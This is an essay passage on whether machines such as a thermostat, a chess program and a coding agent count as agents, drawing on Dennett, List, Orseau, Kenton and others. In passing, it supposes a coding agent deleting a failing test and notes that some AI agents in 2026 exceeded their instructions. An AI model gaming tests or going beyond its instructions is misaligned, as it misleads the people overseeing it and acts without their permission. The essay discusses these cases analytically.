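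None of the three machines meets these conditions. The controller's parts don't produce or repair one another, and a freezing room is bad for the people in it but not for the controller. Losing a thousand games would not change the chess program. If the coding agent fails to fix the dates, the hotel loses bookings, but the model's weights stay on their disks. We could make an agent pay for its own computing time and shut it down when the money ran out. That would give it something like a need for food, but its processes still wouldn't sustain one another as a cell's do.

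According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this account requires metabolism and so excludes artificial systems. But Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and they allow that patterns of brain activity or social habits could also form self-sustaining networks. So they do not rule out an artificial agent in principle. They object to how existing machines are organised, not to their being binary.

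Barandiaran and colleagues' account is harder to apply to people who act against their own survival. A hunger striker is clearly an agent, although she harms the processes that keep her alive. They can say that she is sustaining something else, such as her identity as a member of a movement. That may be right, but the more broadly we define self-maintenance, the less clear it is why a machine couldn't maintain itself in the same sense.

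### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's account doesn't start from what is inside the system. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do:

- From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and facts about what it is made of.
- From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designers intended.
- From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

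We could predict the chess program's next move from its voltages, its code or its aim of winning. Using its aim is much the quickest, as it is with the chess-playing pattern in the Game of Life. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, and he counted anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from it as an intentional system.

The intentional stance is no help with a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. Dennett thought the thermostat was about the simplest artefact for which the stance is useful. "It heats when the room is colder than the setting" is as short as "it wants the room to be at the setting", so neither description has much advantage.

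List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, would not call the thermostat or the chess program a choice-making agent, because he accepts such a description only if it is clearly better than its rivals. We can instead describe the chess program as a function that takes each position to the next. But List acknowledges in a footnote that this description may still rely on a goal if we need the program's scoring of outcomes to say what the function is.

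The intentional stance works fairly well for the coding agent. Without knowing any of its weights, we can predict that it will look for the code that handles dates, run the tests and look again if they fail. But people readily take this stance even towards simple shapes moving in a cartoon. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that claims about a machine's intentions need their own theoretical and empirical support, and don't follow from the vocabulary we use to describe it.

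A language model's beliefs are also harder to infer from its actions than a dog's. We know roughly what a dog wants, so if it runs to the kitchen, we can infer that it probably thinks there is food there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's drives, if it has any, are in dispute, so we are often guessing at both its goals and its beliefs. Suppose the coding agent deletes a test that keeps failing. It might be trying only to make the failures disappear, or it might be trying to repair the site and have concluded that the test was out of date. The deletion alone fits both explanations, but we could tell the agent that the test is correct and see whether it puts the test back.

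Critics also complain that Dennett makes agency a matter of interpretation. List avoids this by treating a successful explanation as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive but isn't the ability itself. On his view, we can be wrong about whether something is an agent, even when treating it as one is convenient.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. A device hypothesis predicts a system's outputs directly from its inputs. An agent hypothesis gives the system a goal and predicts that it will usually do whatever serves that goal best. The observer starts by giving each kind of hypothesis a probability of one half, watches the system and applies Bayes' rule:

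P(agent) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent hypotheses taken together, and D is its probability under the device hypotheses.

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. An agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons, while a device reacts only to its own last move and the contents of the cell ahead.

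Suppose the triangle has just moved right and now takes ten more steps to the right along an empty corridor. On the device view, the observer must learn from scratch what the triangle does in this situation. The probability of "right" starts at 1/4 and rises to 2/5, then 3/6, up to 10/13. The product of these ten probabilities is D = 1/286.

The probability of the steps under the agent view depends on where the balloons are. If the red one is ahead of the triangle and the other three are behind it, the hypothesis that the triangle wants the red balloon gives the ten steps probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, which multiply to 1/11. Red was one of four possible goals, so G is about 1/44, and P(agent) is about 87 per cent. If all four balloons are behind the triangle, the same ten steps give a P(agent) of about 0.04 per cent.

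The method can also favour the agent view for a system that never plans. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained a network that could play well without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of this network would mostly be a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A gate-by-gate account of a language model would be longer still. However, the result depends on which hypotheses the observer considers and how probable they seem at the start, which is why the paper calls its definition relative.

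### Swapping the heater for a cooler

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. They object that a method like Orseau's could mistake the rock for an agent, because that method is based only on what a system actually does.

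They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and slides the opposite way otherwise. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. We can then change one thing at a time:

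| Situation | Chance of cheese if it tries left | Chance of cheese if it tries right |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 30% | 70% |
| Cheese is on the left 90% of the time | 70% | 30% |
| Ice reverses the move 75% of the time | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that learned about either change, for example over many trials, would start going left, while a clockwork mouse that always went right would not. In the paper's diagrams, arrows run from the facts about the ice and the cheese to the mouse's rule for choosing. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for finding these arrows by experiment, so nobody has to decide beforehand which part of a system is the agent.

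Now suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the controller alone. The target is 20 degrees and the room is at 18, so the controller switches the cooler on. The room falls to 17, which is still below the target, so the cooler stays on and the room keeps getting colder. A person at the switch would soon turn the cooler off. The controller's rule stays the same even though it now has the opposite effect, so on this definition the controller is not an agent.

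If its designers had known about the cooler, though, they would have given the controller the opposite rule. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They reason similarly about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Training in a different world would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The finished policy generally isn't, because it doesn't change after training.

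Whether the chess program meets the definition depends on how it chooses its moves. Suppose the rules changed so that whoever gives checkmate loses. A program that reads the rules from a file and searches for the best result would play quite differently once the file was updated, but one that looks up its moves in a stored table would keep giving checkmate. The definition therefore distinguishes between the two programs, even though they made identical moves before the change.

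The coding agent is harder to classify. Its weights stay fixed while it works, like those of a trained policy. But if the command for saving a file began to discard the changes, the next test would fail, the error would appear in the model's input, and the model might save the file another way. This could be a change in its policy or the same policy responding to a different input.

### Agency relative to a frame

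*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that agency always depends on a "reference frame", a set of choices that includes which changes count as adapting. This would mean we can't say whether the coding agent adapts until we make that choice. It adapts if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule from inputs to outputs does.

They take four properties of agency, based largely on those of Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each involves a choice:

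- Boundary: a person using a stick to feel her way may or may not include the stick. We can likewise draw the line around the thermostat alone, or include the heater.
- Source of action: whether a system originates its own actions depends on which variables we put in our account of the causes.
- Goal: any behaviour at all fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have the goal of giving that output, and a rock could have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock.
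- Adaptation: we have to say which changes in behaviour count.

A result from reinforcement learning shows that we can learn little about a system's goals from its behaviour alone. If a system values every outcome at zero, every action is equally good, so anything it does is perfectly rational. To rule out this empty goal, we need a further principle, such as preferring goals that help us make predictions.

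Agency can be real even if it depends on a frame, just as speed is. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both speeds are real. Similarly, once we have chosen the boundary and decided what counts as adapting, whether the controller adapts to the cooler is a matter of fact. The comparison is generous to Abel and colleagues, because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames and they have no such rules for agency. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, with a formal proof still to come.

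Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument doesn't establish that. We can predict the chess program's moves from its goal, but we learn nothing new about the rock by supposing that its goal is to pass for a rock. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. Their argument also applies to people as much as to machines, so it can't show that people are agents and computers aren't.

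Barandiaran and colleagues had already given a reason to resist at least part of this argument. If something is an individual only because an observer draws a line around it, then that observer is an individual only because of another observer, and so on without end. They conclude that some things must set their own boundaries, as a cell does by continually rebuilding its membrane. Abel and colleagues can answer that someone still has to decide how closely two processes must depend on each other to count as one system. That leaves some choice about where a cell ends, but much less than about where a thermostat ends.

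### Whose goals they are

A machine could pass every test so far and still be pursuing goals that came from somebody else. Under the Origin premise, those goals aren't its own. Ada Lovelace made a related point in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to perform.

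In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because people don't see at once everything that follows from what they know. He also asked who could be sure that their own original work hadn't just grown from a seed planted by teaching. He proposed building a machine that would learn as a child does, and said its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

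His point about surprise is a better reply to Lovelace than to the Origin premise. A chess program may surprise its programmer by sacrificing a queen, but the programmer still gave it the goal of winning. His point about teaching is a stronger objection to the premise because it applies to people too.

A newer version of the premise is about subgoals. Nobody tells the coding agent to reproduce the fault, find the function that handles dates or write a new test. It works out these steps itself, but according to this argument, they mean nothing apart from the human aim they serve. If nobody wanted the hotel's dates to be right, the edit that passes the test would be pointless. Sven Nyholm argued similarly in 2018 that we should see such machines as taking part in collaborations that people start, supervise and manage.

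List replies that a system which waits for a prompt may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coast for a long time and deals with threats nobody specified in advance. This is a good reply to the complaint that machines never take the initiative, but it doesn't show that the drone's goal is its own, because it would still be guarding the coast for somebody else.

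People often pursue other people's goals, however, and remain agents. The law uses the word "agent" for someone who acts on another's behalf. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that such a person agrees to act for the other's benefit and under their control, whereas software makes no such agreement. An estate agent who sells your house has taken on your goal for reasons of her own, such as her commission, and could have turned you down. So a goal can come from someone else and still become partly the agent's own. A coding agent may refuse some requests, but it earns no commission, and it is unclear whether it has any reasons of its own for accepting the others.

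Even the goals that we think of as most our own came from outside us. We feel hunger, fear and love for our children because ancestors who felt them left more descendants, and we get many of our other goals from our families and schools. If a goal can't be your own when it came from outside you, then nobody has goals of their own.

A defender of the Origin premise can answer that our hunger can only be ours, because evolution wanted nothing, whereas a company wanted its model to be useful. But parents want things too. A girl whose parents raise her to take over the farm may come to love farming, and we wouldn't say the ambition is still only theirs. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons are distinguished by their ability to reflect on their desires and want to be moved by some of them and not others. If wanting to be moved by a desire also makes it someone's own, the farmer's ambition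 is hers because she now wants to be moved by it, wherever it began. Nobody has shown that a language model relates to its goals in this way. A model's report that it does would be weak evidence, because models also produce inaccurate accounts of how they do arithmetic.

Others say the important difference is that living things have something at stake. This objection is better than the Origin premise and separate from it. If chemists built a bacterium from scratch to make insulin, it would have a purpose set by its makers, but it would still die without food. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that some norms, such as social ones, come from outside an individual, but they require the individual to take the norm on, act by it, and be affected by succeeding or failing. By that standard, the coding agent's goals are not its own, because the agent is not affected by whether the dates are ever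 right.

In 2026 several AI agents exceeded their instructions. This is evidence of goal-directed behaviour, but not that the agents had goals of their own, because they may have been pursuing their assigned tasks by unapproved means. Better evidence would be a system that pursued the same aim across many unrelated tasks, even when this made it do those tasks less well. Such an aim might still be a by-product of training, but the human taste for sugar is in a sense a by-product of evolution, and we still treat it as our own.

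### Fixed steps and open choices

People also object that a program can't choose, because it could never have done anything else. Given the same bits and the same input, a working chip always ends up in the same state.

List replies that whether a system has alternatives depends on the level at which we describe it. Suppose the chess program has two moves that it scores equally, and it breaks the tie by looking at the last bit of a counter:

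| Last bit of the counter | Situation in the game | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two equally good moves | Rook |
| 1 | Two equally good moves | Knight |

Only one move can follow from the full state of a chess program's bits, but more than one can follow from the position and the program's goal alone. So a system can be deterministic at the level of bits but not at the level of chess. List doesn't think this makes the chess program free. He requires that a system be an intentional agent, that it have alternatives at the level of agency, and that its intentions make the difference to what it does. He thinks that if the best way to explain a system is to treat it as choosing between options, it doesn't matter that its gates are deterministic.

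A critic can point out that a fruit machine has the same kind of openness, since its spinning reels may stop at cherries or lemons, and only the details inside the machine determine which. List can accept this without calling the machine an agent, because supposing that it prefers lemons doesn't help explain what it does. The critic can also object that the program was always going to move the knight, because the counter did end in 1, and that saying it could have moved the rook only means that a machine in a slightly different state would have done so. List thinks we need to mean no more than this when we say an agent could have done something else. Anyone dissatisfied with that should be equally dissatisfied with his account of human choice if brains are deterministic.

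Most philosophers think that free will is compatible with determinism; the figure was almost 60 per cent in a survey that List cites. Some of them, including Dennett in some of his work, think that a free agent doesn't need alternatives. Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who supposedly said "I can do no other" when he refused to take back his criticisms of the Church. List thinks Luther could have taken them back, but only by giving up his values. List also doesn't require free choices to be unpredictable. His friends know that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he still chooses it.

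Helen Steward disagrees with all of this. According to *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), she holds that agency is incompatible with determinism and that most animals, perhaps all, are agents. If she is right, these animals are not deterministic, and a machine whose every step is fixed is not an agent. Defenders of the argument from binary operations would then have the difference between computers and living things that they need. But this depends on whether animals really are not deterministic, and in a way that gives them control rather than just random movements.

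A computer that runs on binary operations doesn't have to be deterministic. Engineers can feed it random bits from the electrical noise in a circuit, and it will process them like any other zeros and ones. A heating controller that used such bits to set when the heat comes on would no longer be deterministic, but it would be no more of an agent than before.
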